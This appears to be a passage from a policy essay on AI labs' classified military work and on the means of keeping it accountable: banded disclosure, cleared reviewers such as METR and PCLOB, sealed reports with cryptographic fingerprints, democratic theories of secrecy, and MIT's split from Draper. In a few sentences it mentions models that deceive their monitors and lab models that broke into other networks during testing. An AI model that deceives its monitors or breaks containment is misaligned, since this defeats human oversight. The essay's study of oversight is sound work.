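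The absence of incidents in the third year may only mean that the lab noticed less, since it had more models, weaker safeguards and no visible increase in staff.

If the lab instead used the narrowest bands in the surveillance law, every entry in the table would be 0–99.

### Could an adversary work out the secrets?

Narrower bands make the FBI's objection in the Twitter case more serious. Suppose a lab has publicly acknowledged five classified contracts and its published range then moves from 1–5 to 6–10. A foreign intelligence service would learn that the lab has at least one contract it has not acknowledged. The service would not learn who the customer is, and the information would be a year old, but for some compartmented programmes even the existence of the work is classified.

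The Justice Department's 2014 letter offers a partial solution. It let companies add a general note that their figures "may or may not include" orders subject to the longer delay, without confirming that they had received any. Labs could similarly leave unacknowledged programmes out of their public counts and report them only to cleared officials. Every lab would print the same warning that its figures might be incomplete, whether or not it had such a programme. But readers would then know only the minimum amount of classified work.

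Ranges can also reveal more in combination than separately. Suppose three labs report 1–5, 1–5 and 11–15 deployed models, and the Pentagon announces that the total is exactly 13. That is the lowest total the ranges allow, so anyone could work out that the true numbers are 1, 1 and 11.

The government publishes exact yearly totals of FISA orders, although it must give some small estimates only as "fewer than 500", according to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*. It can publish these totals alongside the companies' own reports because the companies' bands are wide and many companies may receive orders. Only a handful of labs supply models for classified networks, so an exact total published alongside their ranges would reveal much more about each lab. The Pentagon should therefore publish either an exact total or separate ranges for each lab, but not both. If it chooses separate ranges,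 all the labs should use the same bands and calendar years, since overlapping periods would make it easier to tell when a number changed.

Some risk would remain, because officials cannot foresee every fact an adversary might combine with the ranges. That risk is a good reason to leave out customers' names and locations, but a weak reason to withhold a lab's total number of weakened safeguards after a year has passed.

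### What the numbers leave out

An incident count doesn't show how serious the incidents were. One incident could be a badly formatted table that confused an analyst, or a model that deceived its monitor for weeks. Labs could separately count the incidents that need a department-wide response, the most serious group in the House draft, but those numbers would be smaller and easier to trace to a programme. The government may accept no more detail than a yearly yes or no on whether there were any such incidents. Any explanation of what went wrong would have to come in words, through a cleared reviewer or an unclassified summary.

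Publishing incident counts could also discourage labs from looking for incidents. A lab that monitors its models carefully will probably find more problems than a less careful one, and readers who compare only the totals would blame the more careful lab. Publishing staff numbers as well would help only a little, because cleared researchers may still lack access to the logs. An outsider with access would need to check both the count and how the lab produced it.

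### Who would have to agree?

The executive branch could allow these reports without a new law, as it did for surveillance totals in 2014. An agency could approve the format in the original contract, so the lab would not have to negotiate each number later. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a lab might hesitate to ask for this alone. The technology companies had more success when several pressed for the same thing, and a joint request from the Pentagon's AI suppliers would make it harder for officials to punish any one of them.

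A lab could probably start by reporting how many of its safety staff hold security clearances. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm with many defence and intelligence customers, has told investors that about two-thirds of its employees have clearances. A similar figure for a lab's safety team would give the public some idea of how many people could investigate a problem on a classified network.

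## Can cleared reviewers and unclassified summaries stand in for publication?

Nobody can tell from numbers alone why a lab weakened a safeguard or whether the change was dangerous. Someone has to read the secret record and tell the public as much as the law allows. Democracies have long used cleared reviewers in this way to oversee their spy agencies. The results suggest that such reviewers can provide part of what publication would, if they can get the documents and announce conclusions the agency dislikes. Some of the American bodies that do this work have become weaker, and no independent evaluator is publicly known to have reviewed a lab's classified deployment.

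### Who already reads secrets for the public

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the widest access, although the president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, sees much of the Pentagon's work but has more trouble getting access to intelligence agencies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programmes. Outside experts with clearances advise the US surveillance court, which otherwise usually hears only from the government. In Britain, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation may read secret material and reports publicly on how the terrorism laws work.

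An unclassified summary can show that a problem is widespread without identifying the systems that have it. In October 2018, GAO reported that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017, and that one team took full control of a system within a day. GAO named none of the weapons because the details were classified, so a soldier could not tell from the report which ones were vulnerable. A similar report on classified AI could reveal how often models deceive their monitors, but a hospital could not use it to learn which models to worry about.

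Reviewers also need the right skills. In 2016 David Anderson, then Britain's reviewer, examined whether the intelligence agencies needed four powers to collect data or hack devices in bulk. He recruited a cleared technologist, an investigator and a barrister, and they studied about 60 cases. Anderson concluded that the need for three of the powers was proven, and that the need for bulk hacking was plausible but unproven. Parliament adopted his only recommendation, a panel of technical experts to advise the officials who oversee surveillance.

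### The privacy board and the phone records

After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, senators and President Obama asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to examine the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The board's members had clearances, received classified briefings, and studied the cases in which officials thought the programme had helped.

In January 2014 three of the board's five members concluded in its published findings that the law did not authorise the programme. They found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The other two members published dissents. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection and created the panel of advisers to the surveillance court, which the board had also recommended, in a somewhat different form. An appeals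 court had also ruled against the programme by then, so the board was only one cause of the change.

The board had looked at the programme only after a leak. Congress had made it an independent agency in 2007, but for years it had too few members to work, as the Federation of American Scientists described at the time. In late 2015, Congress also barred it from information that an agency considers related to covert action. The board also finished a classified "deep dive" on the CIA before losing its quorum in 2017, according to The Intercept (2017), but the CIA released parts of that work only in 2022.

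*§2000ee Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the board's governing statute, provides for a chair and four other members. In January 2025 the Trump administration fired the board's three Democrats. The remaining Republican could not open or close projects, The Record reported, though staff could continue work the board had already approved. In May, a federal judge ruled that firing two of the Democrats was illegal, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). But in April 2026 the board still had only one member, Beth Williams, who had worked in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

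In 2026 the board produced a report supporting Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Senator Ron Wyden told the public not to "fall for it", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board replied that its staff were following rules the full board had adopted in 2024. The report's conclusions may be right, but readers can no longer compare them with dissents from other members, as they could in 2014.

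### The Senate and the CIA's interrogations

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The CIA gave the committee's staff more than six million pages, but only on computers in a building the agency controlled.

In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a redacted summary, about 500 pages long, of a classified report more than ten times that length. The summary concluded that the CIA's harsh methods had not been an effective way to obtain intelligence and that the agency had misled Congress and the White House. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed important parts of these findings. The next year Congress limited all government interrogators to the methods in an Army manual, a limit Obama had already imposed by executive order.

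In 2010 the committee's staff found that the CIA had removed about 900 documents from their computer system. The White House withheld roughly 9,400 more. CIA personnel later searched the committee's part of the system, and the agency's director apologised after its inspector general confirmed the search. The committee still finished its work because it had years to do it and enough staff to notice that documents were missing. An AI evaluator with a few weeks on a Pentagon computer might not notice missing documents.

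| Body | Main limit on access | Present condition |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | The president can restrict some covert-action briefings to eight leaders | Working, but the majority party controls what they investigate |
| GAO | Intelligence agencies can resist its requests | An acting head took over when the last chief's term ended in December 2025 |
| PCLOB | No access to what agencies consider covert action | One of five members as of April 2026 |
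| Surveillance court's advisers | The court decides when to appoint them and what they see | A 2024 law made appointments more routine in one kind of case but narrowed the issues advisers may raise |
| Britain's Independent Reviewer | No legal power to demand documents | Jonathan Hall, who took the post in 2019, gained a second remit, over state threats, in 2024 |

### What METR could still conclude about Anthropic

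The AI industry's best test of outside review with redactions involved commercial secrets, not classified information. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and read internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

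METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The public can see only some of the evidence. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

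Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That is plausible, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had more than one reasonable interpretation.

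The review was most useful where METR could compare a public document with a private one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". Readers of the public version alone could not have known how close to 2 the company thought it was. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

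METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the review, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Legislators have not seen the missing evidence either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic in November for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work "hard for others to verify". Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted the case for keeping commercial secrets from the public, but not from a committee that scrutinises AI. His argument is strong because a confidential copy would let elected representatives check METR's judgement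 without publishing anything useful to a rival.

### Publishing part now, or all of it later

A government or lab can put what is safe to publish in a public report and the rest in a classified annex. The danger is that it will put findings in the annex just because they are awkward. The two versions of Anthropic's August report show that a public text can also give a different impression from the private one without stating anything false. So a cleared reviewer should read both parts and confirm publicly that the unclassified part is not misleading.

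Redactions are more informative when they come with a reason. Under the Freedom of Information Act, US agencies normally mark each deletion with the exemption that justifies it. SB 53 lets labs describe their redactions in their own words, and readers learn little from a label as broad as Anthropic's "legal compliance". Labs could agree on separate labels for classified information, trade secrets and confidentiality clauses. They could also name the agency responsible for a classification, unless its identity is secret.

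Delaying publication can protect a secret while it matters. The usual ten-year classification period is far too long for AI, since labs replace their models within months. The executive order on classification lets an official tie declassification to an event instead of a date, so an agency could declassify a safety report when it retires the model. It would first have to check that newer models do not share any flaw the report describes, because the report might otherwise show an attacker how to exploit those models.

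### A sealed report with a public fingerprint

If a report is to stay secret for years, the public needs some assurance that nobody will rewrite it in the meantime. A cryptographic commitment provides this. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different result. A lab could use it as follows:

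1. The lab finishes its report, *m*, on the classified network and generates a long random string, *r*.
2. It joins the two and computes the fingerprint *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), where H is the hash function and ‖ means that *m* follows *r*.
3. After the agency agrees that the fingerprint may leave the network, the lab publishes *c* with the date. It seals *m* and *r*, and a separate cleared office keeps a copy.
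4. When the agency declassifies the report, or a cleared reviewer asks for it, the lab hands over *m* and *r*. The reader recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it matches *c*.

The random string stops people from guessing the contents. Without it, if the report were one of ten standard sentences, anyone could compute the ten fingerprints and see which one matched. With 256 random bits added, they would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ possibilities for each sentence. To cheat, the lab would need two different reports with the same fingerprint. The best publicly known general method for finding such a pair with SHA-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

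In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses without naming them. The companies excluded the post-quantum standards, one of which is built from hash functions, but the announcement still justifies some caution. A cautious lab could publish fingerprints from two unrelated hash functions.

A simple fingerprint works only for the whole file, so a lab that released 50 of 60 pages could not prove that those pages were genuine. The lab could instead compute a fingerprint for each section, using a different random string each time, and publish one fingerprint of the full list. If it later released some sections along with the fingerprints of the others, readers could check them against the published fingerprint.

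The method does not show that a report is true or complete. A lab could also seal several versions and later open the most flattering, unless a public register allowed only one fingerprint for each report. The lab could also refuse to open the report, so the contract would have to specify who can demand its opening and when.

Anthropic could try this now with METR's unredacted assessment. If Byrne's committee or a later Congress received a copy, either could check that the text was the original, even if everyone who wrote it had left.

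### What a cleared AI evaluator would need

An evaluator's organisation needs a sponsor to get a facility clearance. If the sponsor is the lab or its military customer, the evaluator depends on the organisation it is reviewing. GAO or an inspector general would be a better sponsor. The lab's contract with the agency should include the safety review as part of the work, so that evaluators have a need to know. It should also settle their access to compartmented programmes before the lab begins work.

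Evaluators would work in a room approved for classified information, where they could read the logs and test a copy of the model themselves rather than only read the lab's own results. They should also keep a list of every file they receive, with its cryptographic hash, so they can prove it if any disappear, as documents did during the Senate's inquiry.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they review and should not depend on it financially. For classified work, they should not depend financially on the agency using the model either. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists favours do not depend on the labs' money, but several rely on the Pentagon's. Congress could instead fund evaluators for several years at a time, or charge all the labs a fee and let a separate body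 choose each lab's evaluator.

Cleared reviewers may have to submit what they write to the government before publication, which could delay a critical report indefinitely. To prevent this, the contract could give the evaluator the right to publish any of three short statements without further review: that it found the safeguards adequate, that it found them inadequate, or that it was refused the access it needed to judge. The agency would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to review anything longer. To avoid exposing a secret programme, the evaluator could issue one verdict a year on all of a lab's classified work. It might also hold back a finding of "inadequate" for a few weeks while the lab repaired an exploitable flaw.

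The evaluator's remit should include judging whether the redactions are necessary, because a reviewer who has seen the withheld material is best placed to do so. METR (2026) noted that it used some unpublished evidence when reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but did not assess whether leaving that evidence out of the report was appropriate.

### Would the reviewers stay independent?

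A reviewer who needs an organisation's cooperation may hesitate to offend it. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Large labs also give METR access and free model use for its wider research. One member of the team studying Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Classified work would worsen the problem, because few AI experts have clearances, many of those who do have worked for the government, and an agency can revoke a clearance.

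Reviewers who depend on a lab can still criticize it. METR (2026) concluded in May that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and Anthropic gave METR much deeper access three months later. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of another review, released in October, or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. These signs are encouraging, but Anthropic chose to invite this scrutiny and could stop.

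Government reviewers have a mixed record too. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, defended the phone records programme in 2013 and fought the CIA over the interrogation report in 2014. The public could not have predicted from her role which programmes she would challenge.

Evaluators would face less pressure if they had fixed terms, were barred for two years from taking jobs with a lab they had reviewed, and had a second team repeat part of their work. But PCLOB's members lost their posts despite having six-year terms. A president cannot dismiss a private evaluator's staff, but the government can still refuse them clearances, and the lab can stop cooperating. The evaluator therefore needs the right to say publicly that it has lost access, and that right has to continue after its contract ends.

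## Does classified work weaken a safety-focused lab's claim to public trust?

A cleared evaluator can give the public a verdict but little of the evidence behind it, so people still have to decide whom to trust. Safety-focused labs say that they deserve trust, and the case that classified work undermines this claim has three premises:

1. These labs ask for trust partly because outsiders can check what they do.
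2. Classified work removes some of what they do from outside checking.
3. A claim to trust that relies on checking weakens as the checking shrinks.

If all three hold, classified work weakens a lab's claim to public trust in proportion to how much the work hides. That is roughly right, but outside checking was never as strong as this reasoning implies, and the damage is not really proportional to the amount hidden.

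### How well could outsiders check the labs before?

Labs also cite their missions and unusual corporate structures as reasons to trust them. People still need to be able to check both, because a mission is weak evidence if nobody can tell whether the lab follows it.

Formal checks on unclassified work are weak. Labs write their own safety frameworks, usually choose their own evaluators and decide what to redact. Even after METR's unusually deep review of Anthropic, the public did not see most of the evidence METR found most informative.

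Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to labs judging their own risks at all. She told The Intercept that their forecasts tend to stress dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race and "speculative 'existential' risks". She argued that letting labs decide which risks matter when lives are at stake subverts democracy, and that independent assessors should decide instead. She also doubted the labs' competence, since OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into other companies' networks during testing.

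Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest, which would exist even if a lab had no military customers. The break-ins only partly support her argument. They show that the labs failed to contain their models, but the labs disclosed the incidents, which also make loss of control look less speculative than she suggests. Classified contracts strengthen her main objection, because a lab might share its forecasts only with a customer that wants to use the product.

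The most reliable checks on commercial models don't need a lab's cooperation. Anyone can open an account, try to get round the safeguards and publish the results. Users complain publicly when a model fails, and journalists and lawyers can investigate. None of this can happen on a classified network. The Pentagon tests models before using them, but it does so for its own purposes, and the public does not see the results.

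### Why the damage is not proportional

How much the public loses when a lab keeps a model classified depends on how closely that model and its safeguards resemble those outsiders can test. Suppose outsiders find nine of a lab's ten models safe, and the tenth is classified. If the tenth is a copy of one of the nine with the same safeguards, the public results are good evidence about it. If the customer wanted a separate model because the ordinary safeguards got in the way, those results are much weaker evidence, though the lab has hidden a tenth of its models in either case.

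Public trust also depends on who decides what to hide. If a lab could classify embarrassing work at will, people would have reason to doubt its public reports too. Government officials control classification, which limits this danger, but a lab still chooses which contracts to sign and which confidentiality clauses to accept.

A lab can protect much of its credibility by promising less openness. It could say that outsiders can check its public models but that people must rely on the government for its classified ones. That claim would be less attractive than a general promise of openness, but classified work would not make it false.

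### What makes a secret acceptable in a democracy?

The moral philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Secrets* (1982) that secrecy is not wrong in itself. According to the extracts in Richard Lee's *Bok*, she held that secrets, unlike lies, don't always need a justification. Her defence rests largely on individuals needing secrecy to plan, act and keep a sense of who they are. A company or an army can't rely on that argument to the same extent, and Kirkus Reviews notes that Bok was more suspicious of secrecy in public life.

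*Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) lists deliberation, surprise and confidentiality as reasons for government secrecy. Officials may need to discuss a plan before announcing it, keep an enemy from anticipating an operation, or protect innocent people's privacy. These reasons could justify hiding draft contract terms, a military target or the personal data in a model's logs, but they don't obviously justify hiding the final rules on what a lab's model may do.

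*Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) argues that citizens need information to hold officials to account, but that some policies would fail if officials made them public. Its main solution is "second-order publicity", in which people openly debate whether to allow a secret without learning the secret itself. For example, a city can decide in public that its police may use unmarked cars, but keep the number plates secret.

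Thompson's full test is stricter, since a secret must also promote "the democratic discussion of the merits of a public policy". Taken literally, this would rule out most military secrets, because hiding a list of targets rarely improves public debate. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, also finds it unclear which democratic values are meant to support both secrecy and openness in Thompson's account. His requirement for open debate about secrecy is still useful without the rest of the theory.

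Public debate does not work for every secret. According to Chinen, Thompson recognised that the controversial part of a policy may be specific to one case, impossible to reveal safely and irreversible. For example, a public debate about AI in targeting could not settle whether to approve a particular strike. For these cases, Thompson suggested either private review by trusted representatives or public debate in general terms, but he conceded that neither usually provides enough accountability.

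Sagar (2013) argues in *Secrets and Leaks* that private review falls short. Lawmakers and judges often lack the information they need and cannot easily assess how much harm disclosure would do. According to the Claremont Review of Books' summary of his argument, if a few lawmakers do get access, the public can't see how they use it, so those lawmakers come under suspicion themselves.

Sagar therefore considers leaks the main way to expose hidden wrongdoing, though he calls them "bitter medicine" because the public can never be sure which ones are reliable. *Secrets and Leaks*, Aftergood's (2014) review of the book, lists Sagar's five conditions for a justified leak. The leak must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, and disclose as little as possible. The leaker must act openly, unless the wrongdoing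 is gross.

Many warnings about AI safety would fail the first of these conditions. If a researcher thinks a military customer has chosen a monitor that is too weak, he has found a danger, but the customer may have acted within its authority. On Sagar's account, the researcher would not be justified in leaking and would have to rely on the overseers he distrusts.

He may be too pessimistic about them. Aftergood points out that the government's own appeals panel fully overturned agencies' classification decisions in 27% of the cases it reviewed between 1996 and 2012, and partly overturned another 41%. That is a good record of independence. But with its current backlog, the panel may be far too slow to help with a model that a lab will replace within months.

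### Applying Thompson's test to OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon passes part of the test. The company published enough of the contract for critics to argue about specific words without needing to know about any military operation. It soon added stronger limits on surveillance, and Nolan reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic".

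But the debate began only after OpenAI had signed. The public also can't judge the contract's oversight terms, because the government redacted that entire section. The deal therefore passes only on the limits that OpenAI published, not on who checks them.

Google's agreement does much worse. The public learned of it from a leak, and a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that it felt as if the company had made the deal "in the dark". An internal memo on military partnerships did not explicitly acknowledge the contract. The leak made some debate possible, but Google deserves no credit for that.

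OpenAI's example strongly suggests that Google could disclose something about its terms, though Google might argue that the Pentagon controls what its suppliers may reveal.

### Has secrecy cost the labs trust?

Secrecy can affect the public's trust in a lab differently from the lab's trustworthiness, which is whether it would behave well when nobody could see it. A lab may keep the public's trust by hiding an unpopular contract, and another may lose it by being honest about one.

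Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. OpenAI disclosed more than Google and faced a larger backlash, including staff dissent, boycotts of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. The DeepMind researcher suspected that Google hoped people had "moved on" by the time of its deal. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI signed first, on the day of Anthropic's deadline, which would have drawn attention however much it disclosed.

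Critics were also angry about the terms, so the backlash is poor evidence about the effect of secrecy. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google could not veto uses of its models and had agreed to change safety filters at the government's request. He could have made the same complaint if Google had published the terms in full. The anonymous researcher did object to secrecy itself and wanted staff to press for more transparency.

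Protests and departures are also an unreliable measure of employees' trust. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. The 2026 letter gathered about a thousand signatures and did not change the company's decision. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff and that Google had since restricted internal communication. Fewer signatures may therefore mean employees are more afraid or harder to organise. Some had not heard of the letter.

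Research on governments gives further reason to doubt that openness always builds trust. In experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea (Grimmelikhuijsen et al., 2013), transparency had little effect on trust in government and sometimes reduced it. In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, Bruno (2017) argues that disclosure often fails to produce the results its supporters promise. He still thinks that people with power owe the public openness, but he wants opponents who can challenge unjustified secrets and people who can interpret what is disclosed.

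The stronger argument for openness is its effect on behaviour. The philosopher David Luban, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that officials who expect publicity are more likely to adopt policies that could withstand it. OpenAI's quick changes to its surveillance terms fit this idea, since a company has less reason to fix a clause it expects to stay secret.

The released contracts do not show that secrecy has made any lab less careful, but they are so heavily redacted that they probably would not show it even if it had. The public has good reason to think that secrecy weakens an incentive to behave well, but not enough evidence to conclude that a particular lab has behaved badly.

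### Three defences of classified work

**The government is elected.** OpenAI defended its agreement by arguing that AI will turn out well only if its developers work closely with democratic institutions. Voters can remove a president but not a lab's chief executive, so it may be better for a lab to accept the government's decisions than to impose its own.

Mokrosinska (2018) argues in *Why states have no right to privacy* that citizens may be able to authorise some decisions without knowing what they are, because the process that produced a democratic decision gives them reason to accept it even if they dislike the result. The philosopher Christopher Kutz objects that people cannot consent to actions they are not allowed to know about. Mokrosinska accepts that officials owe citizens an account of what they do, and compares them to a stockbroker who can't tell a ruined client that the investments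 were a private matter.

Even if she is right, her argument supports the Pentagon's right to keep secrets more than a lab's claim to trust. If a lab tells people to rely on the government's oversight, it can't also cite its classified work as evidence of its good conduct. Khlaaf and the Pentagon both reject giving a private lab the final say, but the Pentagon wants to decide for itself, while Khlaaf wants someone independent to assess the risks.

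A government can also become less accountable when it works through a company. Contractors have resisted requests for information about public work by arguing that disclosure would reveal competitive secrets, according to *Transparency in Jeopardy* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Pentagon's AI contracts are redacted on both military and commercial grounds.

The defence is weakest for people outside the United States, who use American models but have no vote there. Bok (1985) argued in *Secrets and Deception* that nations keep military secrets because they distrust each other, and that this secrecy creates more distrust. A lab's classified work for one country could make its safety assurances less believable in others.

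Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a correct warhead design or an unrepaired flaw in encryption. A lab that published either would be less trustworthy, because a trustworthy lab keeps secrets that protect people. This justifies a lab in withholding those particular facts, but not in hiding the existence of a review or the general limits it places on a customer.

**Refusing classified work would leave the government with less safety expertise.** The Pentagon has other suppliers, so if a careful lab walks away, a less careful one may replace it. Labs and governments can also build safety tools together by sharing some of what they know, as with Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

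This defence is strong only if the lab's experts can change how the model is used. Cleared researchers who can read the logs and stop an unsafe use may well make a classified deployment safer. If they can only install the model and answer questions, the government gains their skill, and the lab's reputation makes the deployment look safer than it is. A lab can also offer some expertise without running models for military operations, for example by helping the government test models.

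### MIT and the Draper Laboratory

Some critics might prefer labs to move classified work into a separate organisation. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this with one of its two large military laboratories during the Vietnam War.

MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, founded by Charles Stark Draper, designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles and for the Apollo moon missions. *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998) reports that it had more than 2,000 employees at the peak of Apollo, half of them on NASA contracts. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began with work on air defence. Time's *Universities* reported in 1969 that the two laboratories were so independent that MIT's administrators had "virtually no control" over which projects they took on. Most of the laboratories' military research was classified.

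On 4 March 1969, students and faculty stopped research for a day in protest. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel under William Pounds, the dean of its management school. *In the Public Interest*, a 2002 MIT faculty report, says the panel wanted MIT to keep both laboratories, add more civilian work, reduce the barriers that secrecy created, and set up a standing committee to review projects.

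The panel's members struggled to agree on what was acceptable. They all judged the Poseidon nuclear missile unsuitable for a university laboratory once it had moved beyond basic research, but they disagreed about vertical-takeoff aircraft. Most thought these might improve travel between cities. The linguist Noam Chomsky, a panel member, argued that governments would use them mainly to suppress rebellions, according to Time.

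By mid-October 1969, MIT's governing body had barred new work on weapons systems intended for operational use. Draper did not object to research on urban problems but asked, "why tear down what we've already built up?" (The Harvard Crimson, *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*, 1969). Later that month, the faculty voted to let the laboratories continue much of their defence work while they looked for civilian projects. Johnson warned that MIT might have to cut its ties with them if it could not find the money (The Harvard Crimson, 1969).

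In May 1970 Johnson announced that the governing body's rule allowed MIT to keep Lincoln Laboratory but not the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then named after Draper. The Draper laboratory became an independent non-profit company on 1 July 1973.

MIT's separation from Draper Laboratory helped MIT more than it reduced secret weapons work. Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* reports that nuclear guidance systems still dominated the laboratory's priorities years later and that many MIT scholars kept their connections to it. MIT had also given up its power to review Draper's projects, and it still had classified research of its own at Lincoln Laboratory, which it kept.

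MIT did gain a much clearer boundary on campus. From 1975 any classified project there needed the provost's approval, and by 2002 no provost had given it. The 2002 committee recommended allowing no classified research on campus and never requiring a student to have a clearance for a thesis. Faculty who needed secret material could use it at Lincoln or Draper. Students could therefore know that research on campus was unclassified without knowing what happened elsewhere.

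An AI lab could set a similar boundary by moving classified work to a subsidiary with its own name, staff and safety reports. The parent could then accurately say that it did no classified work itself. But a military AI model may share flaws with its public version, whereas a missile guidance system has little effect on a university's teaching. If the subsidiary's staff could not warn the parent about them, separation would make the public model less safe. The parent would also still profit from the classified work.

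A complete spin-off would end most of that profit, but it would probably leave the new company with fewer safety researchers. The new company might still license the parent's models, and the parent would then have to decide what it owed the public for uses it could no longer see.

Labs could instead separate classified and unclassified projects within one company. NASA insisted that Apollo stay unclassified even though it drew heavily on military technology and shared a laboratory with secret missile work. An AI lab could similarly ask that the shared base model, its training and its safety tests stay unclassified, and that only the military adaptation be secret. Outsiders could then continue to check the part that both versions share, and the lab could state exactly what they cannot check.
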